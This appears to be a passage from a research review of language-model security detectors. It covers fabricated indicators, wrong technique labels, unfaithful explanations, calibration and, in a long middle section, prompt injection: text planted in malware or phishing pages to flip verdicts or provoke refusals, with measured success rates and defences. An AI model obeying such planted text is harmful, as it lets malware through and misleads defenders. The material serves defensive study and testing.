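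### Lower numerical precision

Operators often store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller machine. Basciano and colleagues measured how this affects CLM-8B's trained readout, using 1,013 files and an unchanged threshold.

| Machine and weights | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation, 16-bit | 0.9922 | 90.33% | 1.94% |
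| Workstation, 5-bit | 0.9859 | 60.40% | 0.43% |
| Laptop, 5-bit | 0.9827 | 52.19% | 0.22% |

About 30 percentage points of the fall from 90.33% to 52.19% came with the 5-bit weights, and the other eight came with the move to the laptop.

As with the 2017 malware, the ranking held up, but the scores had shifted towards "benign", so the old threshold no longer suited them. A new threshold would probably recover much of the lost recall but cause more false alarms. Fewer bits did not always mean lower recall. On the laptop, recall was 50.55% with 6-bit weights and 53.28% with 4-bit ones.

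### Freezing the whole configuration

A threshold is valid only for the configuration that produced the scores. Basciano and colleagues therefore treat the wording of the questions as part of each detector and recommend a separate threshold for each type of machine. An operator can go further and give one version number to the full prompt, option order, evidence format, model snapshot, weight precision and threshold. A change to any of these then creates a new detector that needs its own test.

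*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it whenever the model, prompt or retrieval method changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds continuous monitoring and "canary" cases, whose answers can reveal that a hosted model has changed. For a security detector, the comparison between old and new versions should list every verdict that changed in either direction. Running the old version twice gives a baseline for how many verdicts change between identical runs.

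The test set must be large enough to reveal the errors that matter. If the underlying false positive rate is 1%, an operator testing 300 benign files should expect three false alarms, but would see six or more by chance about one time in twelve. A real doubling of the rate could therefore easily go unnoticed. With 3,000 files, a rise from 30 false alarms to 60 would be unmistakable.

Freezing a detector preserves its known behaviour, including its mistakes. If a paraphrase would change a quarter of the verdicts, fixing one wording hides that uncertainty from users without making the chosen wording right. The operator still has to compare several wordings on labelled files before choosing one. A frozen detector also needs tests on recent artifacts because attacks keep changing. A company that rents its model cannot freeze it indefinitely, as Saul and colleagues found when Google withdrew Gemini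 3 Pro in the middle of their experiment.

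## Invented indicators, wrong technique labels and unfaithful explanations

Analysts act on explanations as well as verdicts. They block the domains that an explanation mentions and search other machines for the techniques it names, so a bad explanation can waste their time or mislead them even when the verdict is correct.

### What can be wrong with an explanation

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models turn published articles about attacks into threat reports. In one case, a model took a commit identifier from an article, which marks a saved version of a project's source code, and reported it as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file that the article never mentioned. The two are easy to confuse because the version-control system Git commonly uses SHA-1 hashes as commit identifiers. A security team that searched its machines for that hash would find nothing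 and might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

A model can also attach the wrong ATT&CK label to a real behaviour. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model gave the identifier T1556.004 with the name "Bypass User Account Control", which refers to a way of gaining administrator rights on Windows. T1556.004 is ATT&CK's identifier for tampering with how network devices check logins. Only the name was wrong, so software that reads only the identifier would record the correct technique, but an analyst who reads only the name would look for the wrong one.

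Even a true statement about the artifact may not be the reason for the verdict. S1Mal, a combined detector built by Basciano and colleagues, presents CLM-8B's answers to the 32 behaviour questions as the evidence behind each decision. But it also uses a score from a trained readout, which isn't tied to any named behaviour. S1Mal caught 93.47% of the malware, whereas the behaviour questions alone caught 57.90% at a similar false positive rate. So at least 35% of all the malware consisted of files that S1Mal flagged but the questions alone would have missed. An analyst could confirm every behaviour listed for such a file and still not know why S1Mal flagged it.

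### Asking about things that are not there

Fabrication is easiest to measure with questions whose answers are already known. Basciano and colleagues chose imported functions, strings and capabilities that were absent from a program's evidence text, then asked each model whether they were present, so every "yes" was a fabrication. The method comes from POPE, a test that asks image models about objects missing from a picture.

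The results depended on how the researchers chose the absent items.

| Absent items chosen | Fabrication rate, range across ten models | CLM-8B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.00% to 16.52% | 10.63% |
| From the most common items | 0.12% to 19.07% | 1.29% |
| From items that often occur with those present | 0.00% to 19.81% | 1.10% |

The last group is meant to be the hardest. A program that reserves memory in another process usually also writes to it, so a model might assume the writing function is present. CLM-8B avoided this mistake and did worst on random items, mainly names of imported functions. It never claimed an absent capability was present.

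A fabrication rate means little without a matching test on items that are present, because a model that always answered "no" would have a fabrication rate of 0%. CLM-8B confirmed 94.54% of the present items, so its low fabrication rates on the two harder groups do not come from answering "no" to everything.

Even a modest fabrication rate can make many of the reported findings false if most of the questions concern absent items. Suppose an operator asks CLM-8B about 100 items, ten of them present and 90 absent and chosen at random. At the measured rates, it would correctly confirm about nine of the present items and wrongly confirm about ten of the absent ones, so roughly half of its "yes" answers would be false. If the absent items came from the last group in the table, it would wrongly confirm only about one.

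These rates apply to small models answering fixed questions. A large model writing a free-form report may mostly mention details from the evidence it was given, so the share of invented statements could be much lower. It could also be higher if the model pads a thin report with typical malware behaviour.

### Indicators in malicious Python packages

Ryan and colleagues tested 13 models on 47 types of indicator, using 370 malicious Python packages in which earlier researchers had labelled the harmful lines of code. They compared 50,892 usable responses with the 2,962 reference labels.

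| Contents of the response | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Some correct indicators, some missed, some false | 73.9% |
| Some correct, some missed, none false | 16.2% |
| None correct, some false | 6.8% |
| All correct, plus some false | 2.1% |
| No indicators reported | 0.7% |
| Exactly the reference indicators | 0.3% |

Precision was 0.70 and recall was 0.41, weighted by how often each indicator occurred. An exact match is a strict standard because packages often had eight or nine indicators, and 92.2% of responses included at least one correct indicator.

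Ryan and colleagues call every false label a "hallucination", but many came from misreading real code. The models wrongly reported a "payload dropper", code that downloads further malware, 10,554 times. A package that downloads a harmless program contains a network request, which the models often treated as proof of an attack. They made a similar mistake with ordinary installation code, which led to 12,109 false reports of "install-time execution". The eight most over-reported labels alone added slightly more than one false label per response. The study does not separate these misreadings from indicators with no basis in the code, so its false-label counts do not show how often the models invented indicators.

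Some of the misses also stem more from missing evidence than from the models themselves. "Combosquatting" means adding words to the name of a popular package so that people install the wrong one. The models missed it 97.2% of the time, but they had no download statistics to show which packages were popular. Likewise, they could not look up whether an author had published malware before.

The reference labels were sometimes wrong too. For the package secretinspector, they listed a reverse shell, which would give an attacker remote control, but the package's author had commented out that code, so it could not run. Qwen-3-4B instead reported a live shell command elsewhere in the file. The scoring counted this as a complete failure, but Ryan and colleagues judged the model's answer more accurate than the reference. For another package, upggrade-requests, the model reported "typosquatting" (imitating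 a package name with a misspelling) where the reference said "combosquatting". The model's label was wrong but would still direct an analyst to the right problem. Ryan and colleagues do not count how often either kind of error occurred.

Most of the 13 models were small open ones, and none was among the strongest of late 2026. Average F1 for indicators ranged from 0.15 for Granite-4.0-H-Small to 0.65 for Gemma-4-31B. The packages were also unusually short. Average F1 was 0.38 on packages with more than 34 lines of code, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 on shorter ones, so even longer packages could well be harder still.

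### Precise but incomplete lists

In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on producing threat intelligence and tested newer models on that task. They ran malware in a sandbox and gave 45 of the resulting reports to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2. Each model had to pick out the files, registry keys, network addresses and other traces that belonged to the attack. The researchers ran each model three times per report and kept only items that appeared in at least two runs.

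They compared the models with two simple rules, one that listed everything in the report and one that listed everything the malware had created or modified.

| Method | Correct indicators | False indicators | Missed indicators | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List everything | 1,472 | 15,019 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| List what was created or modified | 1,472 | 2,115 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
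| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 1,107 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 1,109 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 1,011 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

On file indicators alone, the models' average precision was 0.80, compared with 0.07 and 0.40 for the two rules. However, the models missed 69% to 75% of all labelled indicators, and the second rule had a higher F1 score (0.58) than all three models (0.37 to 0.39).

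F1 is probably the wrong measure for a shared blocklist. Vasan and colleagues point out that a false indicator can cause false alarms at every organisation that uses the list, whereas a missed one loses a single chance to detect the attack. For a blocklist, then, the models are clearly better than the rules. But someone cleaning an infected computer needs to know everything the malware changed, so the second rule's long list would be a better starting point for them.

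The models tended to choose items that looked malicious and miss ordinary-looking ones, such as files the malware had modified in a legitimate program's folder. The low recall somewhat overstates the loss, because many of the labelled indicators were nearly identical file paths produced by one behaviour, and an analyst may need only a few of them to understand what happened.

This test measures how well a model selects indicators more than whether it invents them, because a harmless file path copied correctly from the report counts as a false indicator.

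### Techniques without enough evidence

Vasan and colleagues also asked the models which ATT&CK techniques each sandbox report showed. All three had an F1 of 0.71 or 0.72, compared with 0.16 for Sigma, a public library of detection rules. Sigma was a weak baseline here because almost half of its applicable rules look for suspicious program launches and commands, and malware that calls the operating system directly produces few of those.

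Claude Opus 4.8 found 227 of the 254 labelled techniques but added 161 that the labels did not support, so about 41% of its list was wrong. GLM 5.2 listed fewer techniques, finding 186 and adding 74 unsupported ones, or about 28% of its list. When a model chose the right technique, it usually chose the right sub-technique too. The errors therefore seem to come from misjudging whether a particular report contained enough evidence for a technique, rather than from poor knowledge of the catalogue.

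The older models in Chen and colleagues' test, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, did much worse, with precision of at most 0.35 and recall of at most 0.23. They worked from news articles and published reports instead of sandbox logs, so the gap does not measure progress. Still, the old figures are a poor guide to how current models perform.

A wrong technique label can point an investigation towards the wrong attacker. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) found that 52 of the 152 threat groups in ATT&CK had at least one technique listed for no other group. For example, APT12 is the only group listed as using "DNS Calculation", in which malware calculates the address and port to contact from the answers to its domain lookups. If a model wrongly reported this technique, an analyst might suspect APT12.

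However, ATT&CK's records are incomplete, which weakens such conclusions and any test that uses the records as its answer key. Saha and colleagues searched the reports that ATT&CK cites and found 470 technique identifiers in 122 of them, covering 63 groups. ATT&CK's entries for all 152 groups listed only 451 techniques. A technique that appears unique to one group may be missing from the entries for others.

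### Mistakes in generated detection rules

Errors have a more direct effect when a model writes a detection rule, because software then applies the rule to live traffic. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 27 open models write rules for Snort, a program that raises an alert when network traffic matches a rule. Given descriptions of a network and its known vulnerabilities, the models produced 2,871 candidate rules, of which 1,863 were valid Snort code. The study reports "logic hallucinations" in 12% of cases.

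Ten people with experience in network security then reviewed rules written by DeepSeek-R1 70B. They judged only 37.5% positively, even though the researchers had already filtered out hallucinated rules. One rule monitored port 22 for a service that ran on port 2222. Another was supposed to detect password guessing against SSH, a remote-login protocol, but matched SMB, which Windows uses for file sharing. A third looked for an old version of SMB in the wrong kind of network traffic.

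An analyst who received an alert from the second rule would investigate an SSH attack that the rule could not detect. The rule passed the Snort compiler, which checks only syntax. Reviewers with at least three years' experience were harsher than the rest, rejecting 11 of the 16 rules they judged, so less experienced reviewers may miss such mistakes.

### Whether the stated reason drove the verdict

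A rationale is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the verdict. A true rationale can still be unfaithful. Suppose a model flags an email because it contains the word "urgent", but gives a mismatch between the sender's domain and the bank's as the reason. The domains do differ, so the rationale is true and useful. But it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the next verdict, because the model might not flag a phishing email that has the same mismatch but lacks the word "urgent".

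Kuikel and colleagues tested this in June 2025 with a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares the words that influence the label with the words that influence the explanation. To estimate the influence of one token on the label, they hid random parts of the email and measured how much the label's probability changed when they revealed that token. Averaged over N such trials, the influence of token j is

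φⱼ = (1/N) Σ [P(visible tokens and j) − P(visible tokens)].

They divided each influence by the total size of all the influences to make long and short emails comparable. They then calculated a second set of influences for the explanation and took the cosine similarity of the two sets. A score of 1 means the same tokens matter in the same proportions, and a score near 0 means the two sets have little in common.

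Suppose "urgent", "bank" and "Tuesday" have influences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the label, but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the explanation. The similarity is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46. The explanation depends mostly on "Tuesday", which hardly affected the label.

| Model | Average CC-SHAP, phishing | Phishing emails caught | Legitimate emails passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.966 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.955 | 30% | 100% |
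| WizardLM-2 7B | 0.123 | 80% | 95% |

The two models with closely matching influences missed most of the phishing, while the one with poorly matching influences caught most of it. In one example, an email invited Chase Bank customers to take an "urgent" security survey. Llama 2 called it legitimate, partly on the grounds that the sender's name matched the company in the subject line, and had a CC-SHAP score of 0.991. WizardLM-2 correctly called it phishing, citing the suspicious sender address, and scored 0.285. Llama 2 may well have explained its verdict faithfully, even though its reasoning was poor.

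The test used only 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails and three small models that are now old, so it does not show that accuracy and faithfulness generally conflict. A bigger sample would also not fix a limitation of CC-SHAP, which measures which words influenced the explanation but not whether the explanation mentions them. For example, the word "urgent" could strongly influence both the verdict and the explanation, even if the explanation discusses only the domain.

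A more direct test is to remove the evidence for the stated reason and see whether the verdict changes. If the model's explanation for flagging a program is that it injects code into another process, researchers can delete the evidence of injection and run the model again. A changed verdict is good evidence that the reason mattered, but an unchanged one is harder to interpret because the remaining evidence may have been enough by itself. Basciano and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in CLM-8B's trained readout, which ranked files about equally well when they removed any one section of the evidence.

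A detector can ensure that the reasons it displays contribute to the verdict by calculating the verdict only from those reasons. A detector that uses only the answers to the behaviour questions does this, and anyone can change an answer and recalculate the result. With CLM-8B, however, working without the readout would mean missing the extra malware that S1Mal caught with its help.

### Checking claims against the evidence

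Ordinary software can catch many fabrications. Hakim and colleagues' phishing detector, CyberCane, checks each claim in an explanation against stored evidence. If the claim is that an email links to a certain domain, a program can search the email's links for that domain and reject the claim if the domain is missing. A similar lookup in the ATT&CK catalogue would have caught the mismatch between T1556.004 and the name given for it.

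Checking that a value appears in the source is not enough, because the commit identifier that a model mistook for a malware hash really was in the article. The evidence store also has to record what each value is and where it came from. Links between items can be wrong even when the items are genuine. When Vasan and colleagues had models convert an analyst's findings into a standard format for sharing, only 38 of the 73 links that GLM 5.2 made between programs and techniques or file hashes were correct. Vasan and colleagues suggest requiring each link to name the finding that supports it.

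Chen and colleagues tested a system that checks details against outside databases such as VirusTotal. Its precision on indicators was about two to five percentage points higher than when the same models worked alone. They claim a gain of 26 points in the text, but their results table does not support that figure. The system also used web searches and expert feedback, so the database checks may account for only part of the gain.

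Some claims cannot be checked by looking up a value. EVIDENT turns a model's assumptions into code that an analyser can test. This suits a claim such as "the program reads saved passwords and sends them to a remote server", because an analyser may be able to trace whether the passwords reach the network request. If it finds no such path, the claim needs rechecking, although disguised code can hide a real path. If it finds one, the program may still be a password manager synchronising a user's accounts. A test written by a model may also check the wrong thing, just as a valid Snort rule can detect the wrong attack.

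None of these checks corrects a true observation that the model weighs badly, as Gemini did with the changed proxy settings.

### Why a second model is weak proof

Another common remedy is to have a second model, or the same model in a second pass, review the explanation. This can catch careless errors, especially if the reviewer has to quote the evidence for each claim. But the reviewer's approval is much weaker evidence that the explanation is correct if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first model.

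If a model makes 100 false claims and a second model, whose errors are independent of the first's, reviews them and wrongly accepts 10%, 10 false claims remain. If half of the false claims instead come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer accepts all 50 of those and 10% of the rest, so 55 remain.

Vasan and colleagues found signs of such shared mistakes even among models from three different companies. Every model missed the same ten techniques in some reports where the evidence supported them, and reported those techniques in others where it did not. All three also missed masquerading, in which malware poses as something legitimate, although the labels included it in 21 reports. These errors remained even though the researchers had discarded anything that appeared in only one of three runs.

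A reviewer can also remove correct findings, as skillspector's second pass probably did for some of the malicious agent skills it missed.

A model reviewer is more useful when it has information the first model lacked. Chen and colleagues used a model to grade written threat reports. After two rounds of adjustment, its grades agreed with those of human experts more than 95% of the time. But they gave it the correct answer to compare against, which nobody has for new malware. In live use, the closest substitute is the original record, such as the sandbox log or the email's headers. If the reviewer is given only the first model's summary, it cannot check whether the summary omitted or invented anything.

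## How text planted in an artifact can steer its own verdict

Checking a model's claims against the original record is not enough, because the attacker wrote part of that record. Malware authors choose the strings in their programs, and phishers write the whole email. Both can include text meant to steer the model's verdict, which is called prompt injection.

### Instructions and evidence in one stream

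A detector's prompt contains the operator's instructions and the evidence bundle, which the model processes as one sequence of tokens. Any token can affect the probability of the verdict. Training makes models tend to give more weight to the operator's words than to quoted material, but does not guarantee it. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) attributes the weakness to the lack of a dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

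Detectors that don't interpret language avoid the problem. When Choi planted instruction-like text in the evidence for malicious programs, the results of a fixed rule set didn't change. However, the rules caught only 34.1% of the malware either way.

Planted text can give the model a command, such as to return a particular answer, or make a false claim of legitimacy, for example about who made the program or what it is for. A filter that searches for sentences addressing an AI or giving it orders may miss a false claim, because the claim can look just like the product descriptions in ordinary software. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the file may not help either, because the model can believe a false claim without following any instruction. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that false claims of legitimacy could flip verdicts and that a defensive prompt only partly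 helped.

Some attackers plant text to prevent a verdict, for instance by provoking the model to refuse. If the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as a pass, the refusal lets the malware through.

### Why resistant answers still produced a weak detector

Basciano and colleagues planted 14 texts in the evidence for malicious and benign Windows programs. The texts, which included commands, false claims and fabricated evidence, moved 70.50% of CLM-8B's malware verdicts towards benign, but only 11.05% of its answers to the narrow behaviour questions. A general assurance that a program is safe bears directly on whether it is malware, but has little bearing on whether it writes code into another process, and the evidence of that behaviour is still there.

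The detectors built on these outputs fared differently. The table shows recall at thresholds set to allow about 1% false positives on ordinary files.

| Method | Recall, original evidence | Recall, with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict question | 6.50% | 0.00% |
| Behaviour questions, combined | 59.50% | 1.50% |
| Trained readout | 88.00% | 72.00% |
| S1Mal (behaviour answers plus readout) | 89.50% | 52.00% |

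The behaviour answers changed little, yet the detector that combined them lost nearly all its recall because the planted text pushed the answers in the same direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that the detector adds up 32 answers. If each is off by 0.1 in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by about 0.6. If each is off by 0.1 towards benign, the total is off by 3.2. A malicious file that had cleared the threshold by 2 would usually still be flagged after the random errors, but not after the one-sided ones. The real combiner was a set of decision trees, but it had the same weakness because it had learned from untampered evidence, where a lower answer usually meant that the program showed less of that behaviour. Harmless padding caused a similar but smaller loss.

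The trained readout kept more of its recall but raised many false alarms. It flagged 23.26% of benign files that contained planted text, compared with 1.11% of benign files in the main test. Basciano and colleagues conclude that the readout treated the text itself as a sign of malice. Benign software might also contain similar text, such as examples in a security product or prompts in a program with AI features.

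S1Mal's results fell between those of its two parts. The behaviour answers pulled its scores towards benign, which lowered its recall but also kept its false positive rate on these files to 9.30%. Both false positive rates may come from a sample of only 43 files, since 10 and 4 false positives would give exactly these percentages.

### Mixed results from larger models

Choi ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.2, using 182 programs, half of them malicious. As in the main test, the prompts marked text from the file as untrusted.

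Across the three models, planted instructions caused no clear change in recall. It rose by 3.0 percentage points for direct labels (95% interval −0.4 to 6.6) and fell by 1.5 points for scored claims (−7.7 to 4.5). With scored claims, however, Gemini stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious programs it had flagged without the planted text, while Gemma stopped flagging five of 75 and GLM none of 64.

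These losses add up to 33, but a net fall of 1.5 points is only about four judgements, so nearly 30 malicious programs must have gained an alert. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, which was large for Gemini's scored claims. In other cases, a model may have recognised the planted text as a sign of tampering. An operator who saw only the pooled result would miss the failure in Gemini's configuration.

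Benign-looking material affected direct labels more clearly than planted instructions did. It lowered their recall by 4.4 points (interval 1.5 to 8.1) and left scored claims almost unchanged. Choi altered the text evidence instead of the programs, as did Basciano and colleagues. A real attacker would also have to get the text through the analysis tools, but could keep adjusting it until it worked.

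### Phishing pages and a layered defence

The effect on phishing detectors was larger. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested four models on 2,000 mock phishing pages with planted text. All four had identified the same pages as phishing without the planted text. An attack counted as successful if the model returned anything other than a valid phishing verdict, including a refusal or an unreadable reply.

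The defence had three parts. A stricter prompt marked page content as untrusted and told the model to ignore any instructions in it. A lookup supplied the real domains of the brand the page seemed to represent. Ordinary software checked that the reply had the required format. The table compares this defence with a simple prompt and includes false alarms on 250 ordinary websites.

| Model | Attacks succeeded, simple prompt | Attacks succeeded, defended | Benign sites flagged, simple prompt | Benign sites flagged, defended |
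|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

The defence helped every model, but only GPT-5 came close to full protection. Gemma's improvement came with false alarms on a quarter of the benign sites.

When Koide and colleagues planted text in copies of 25 real phishing sites, attacks on the defended GPT-5 succeeded 8.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% on the mock pages. The other three defended models did slightly or clearly better than on the mock pages, but attacks on them still succeeded 20.4% to 48.0% of the time. With the simple prompt, attacks on the four models succeeded 52.0% to 77.8% of the time.

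More detailed instructions alone do not reliably protect a detector. A longer phishing-detection prompt from earlier research, used without the other protections, cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 to 10.1% on mock pages but raised it from 65.1% to 76.2% for Grok.

Of the three parts, only the lookup gives the model evidence the attacker didn't write. It also takes the most work to maintain, because someone has to keep the list of brands and domains complete and current. With GPT-5, the defence's own processing took 3.08 of the 14.65 seconds needed per site, and the 3.08 seconds don't include any extra time the model took to process the longer prompt.

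### Planted text in real malware

Malware authors have been trying to steer AI verdicts with planted text since at least 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program uploaded to VirusTotal that June. It looked like an unfinished prototype and contained a command for AI tools. The researchers tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models ignored the command and continued their analysis.

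Later attempts sometimes worked. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, written for the security firm Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 samples from four malware families, all collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Because that figure covers only the most successful techniques under test conditions, it does not show how often planted text defeats detectors in live use.

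Attackers also copy each other. One early sample contained a short note that falsely described the script as harmless. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same note in nine other scripts by at least four actors. This reuse shows that the technique takes little effort, but not that it worked for any of them.

Two reports from 2026 link planted text to state-aligned groups. ESET found such text in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes it in Mac malware that the company attributes with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity. In both cases, the text seemed designed to make an AI tool stop or refuse its analysis rather than return a benign verdict. The reports infer this purpose from the text itself, which doesn't show whether the tactic worked.

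### Marking text and separating facts from claims

The easiest defence to add is a few lines in the prompt that mark the artifact's text as untrusted. Choi's prompts already did this and Gemini still lost 28 alerts, so the defence can fail badly. It is worth including, but an operator should test it on each model and output format.

A stronger approach is to separate what the tools have verified from what the artifact's author claims. If a program's text names a well-known publisher, the evidence bundle could list the name as a claim and the signature check's result as a verified fact. The bundle could then show when the claim has no support. Verified facts can still mislead. A valid signature identifies the signer but doesn't prove that the program is safe, and an attacker can add ordinary functions that the tools would correctly report but that have nothing to do with the file's purpose.

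SentinelLABS goes further and advises developers to be prepared to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. How much this hurts detection depends on the artifact and the detector. CLM-8B's trained readout ranked programs about as well without their quoted strings, but Choi's larger models caught less malware without certain indicator fields. For emails and agent skills, this defence is mostly unavailable because the detector has to judge the text itself. A skill consists largely of instructions to a model, so commands in one are not unusual.

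### Why a warning made detection worse

Basciano and colleagues also tested a screen that searches a file's strings for text addressed to an analyst. It flagged all 14 planted texts and none of ten benign strings. When it found a match, it left the text in place and added a warning line to the evidence.

Adding the warning lowered the trained readout's recall further, from 72.00% with planted text alone to 33.00%, and S1Mal's from 52.00% to 28.00%.

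The trained readout learned from labelled files to associate the warning with harmless files, although a person would find the warning suspicious. On the development files, the screen flagged 16.67% of benign programs and only 2.00% of malware. In a set with equal numbers of each, about 89% of the flagged files would be benign.

The check on ten benign strings had not revealed this problem. The evidence for one program can include up to 40 strings, so a small chance of a false match on each string can add up to a substantial chance of at least one in the whole file.

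Basciano and colleagues recommend showing the warning to the analyst separately from the evidence that the model processes. Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it must appear in plain text. That argument is more convincing for commands than for false claims, which can resemble ordinary documentation. Recognising 14 known texts is also weak evidence that a screen would recognise new ones.

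The warning also should not count as proof of malice. If one file in a hundred is malicious and the screen flags all of those plus 16.67% of benign files, only about 6% of the flagged files will be malicious. A more cautious rule would let the warning block an automatic benign verdict and send the file to a person. At the measured rate, people would have to review about one benign program in six, so a busy team would need a screen with far fewer false alarms.

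## How to measure whether stated confidence can be trusted

A team that cannot review every file can use the detector's stated confidence to decide which verdicts to accept unchecked. This works well only if verdicts stated at 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. Checking that requires labelled artifacts, and the result depends heavily on how the detector produces the confidence score.

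### Four sources of a confidence number

| Source | What it needs | Cost per artifact | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure the model writes | A line in the prompt | A few tokens, or one more request | Always available |
| The probability of the answer token | Access to token probabilities | Almost nothing beyond the verdict | Only if the provider returns them |
| Agreement over repeated samples | Several runs with some randomness | The full price of every run | Always available |
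| A trained score | Labelled artifacts and the model's internal representation | Little, once trained | Rarely available |

Only some providers return token probabilities. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested three commercial models in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* and could get token probabilities only from GPT-4o. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) got them from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, but not from the service that hosted Qwen3-Coder-Next, even though that model's weights are public.

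Hosted decision models such as TypeSafe's Jev avoid the access problem because they normally output probabilities, but the user still has to know what the returned field means. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) found a commercial decision model reasonably well calibrated, but only when the vendor's uncertainty field was interpreted correctly.

### Two ways to score it

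To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts the verdicts into groups with similar confidence, called bins. In each bin, the tester takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an example with 1,000 cases.

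| Stated confidence | Cases | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.12, so the stated confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average. This detector is overconfident, but ECE does not show the direction of the error. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a test of decision models inside AI agents, Vega-27B had an ECE of 0.266 because it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 51% and an accuracy of 78%.

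The Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A correct verdict given with 0.95 confidence scores 0.0025, and a wrong one scores 0.9025. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

The detector in the example has a Brier score of about 0.20. Changing its three confidence levels to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 would reduce its ECE to zero but its Brier score only to 0.18. The remaining error comes from weak discrimination, meaning that the detector's confidence doesn't separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones very well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the Brier score as a combination of calibration and refinement, where refinement depends on how well the probabilities separate the cases.

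### Figures the model writes

*JEV vs. LLMs* compared Jev with three language models on 1,500 emails, 740 of them phishing. The language models wrote a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. Jev returned a label and confidence directly. The study converted each confidence into a probability of phishing, so a "legitimate" label with confidence 0.9 became 0.1.

| System | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
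|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.67% | 0.1698 | 0.1594 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.93% | 0.1762 | 0.1618 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.20% | 0.2013 | 0.1827 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.84% | 0.2318 | 0.2176 |

Every system's stated confidence was off by about 16 points or more on average, and Llama's Brier score is only slightly better than always answering 0.5. Jev's lead over Nemotron on ECE is too small to mean much, since each system ran once.

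These figures are a poor estimate for a working mail filter because the systems never saw the body of a message. They got only the sender, the subject line and a few features such as an urgency score and the number of spelling errors. With so little information, even Jev flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails, a rate calculated from its published precision and recall. Ganiuly and Smaiyl reported much lower ECEs on phishing emails, 0.030 to 0.043, but they used message text and measured ECE after correcting the confidence scores.

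Siddiq and colleagues found larger errors when models judged their own code. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 12,000 solutions to 100 Python tasks with security pitfalls. In a separate request, each model stated the probability that its code was secure. Automated tests found that 5% to 17% of the code both worked and resisted attack.

| Model | ECE of written confidence | Insecure code rated 0.8 or higher, share of all outputs |
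|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.463 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.254 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.414 | 38.3% |

Part of this error comes from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. The prompt instructed the model to assume its code passed the functional tests, but the scoring counted code that failed them as insecure. A malware test can have the same mismatch, for example if the prompt is about malicious programs but the labels also include adware.

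All three models did even worse on 125 tasks that required fixing a known vulnerability in a real project, where each had an ECE between 0.697 and 0.734.

The size of the errors does not carry over to detectors, because these models are older and a detector judges other people's programs. The gap between small tasks and real projects is more relevant. A detector may look much better calibrated on short, tidy evidence than on the long, messy evidence bundles it gets in use.

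### Token probabilities

Token probabilities did even worse in the code study, with an ECE of about 0.80. But Siddiq and colleagues combined the probabilities of all the tokens in the generated code, which measures how predictable the code was, and predictable code can easily be insecure. A detector should use the probability of the verdict itself, as Basciano and colleagues did with "Yes" and "No".

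The probability a model assigns to its label can also be far too high. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, a Gemma model's answer probabilities gave an average confidence of 0.98, but its accuracy was 0.79. If a model writes its reasons before its label, the label's probability also depends on those reasons. It can be close to 100% even when another run would produce different reasons and the opposite label.

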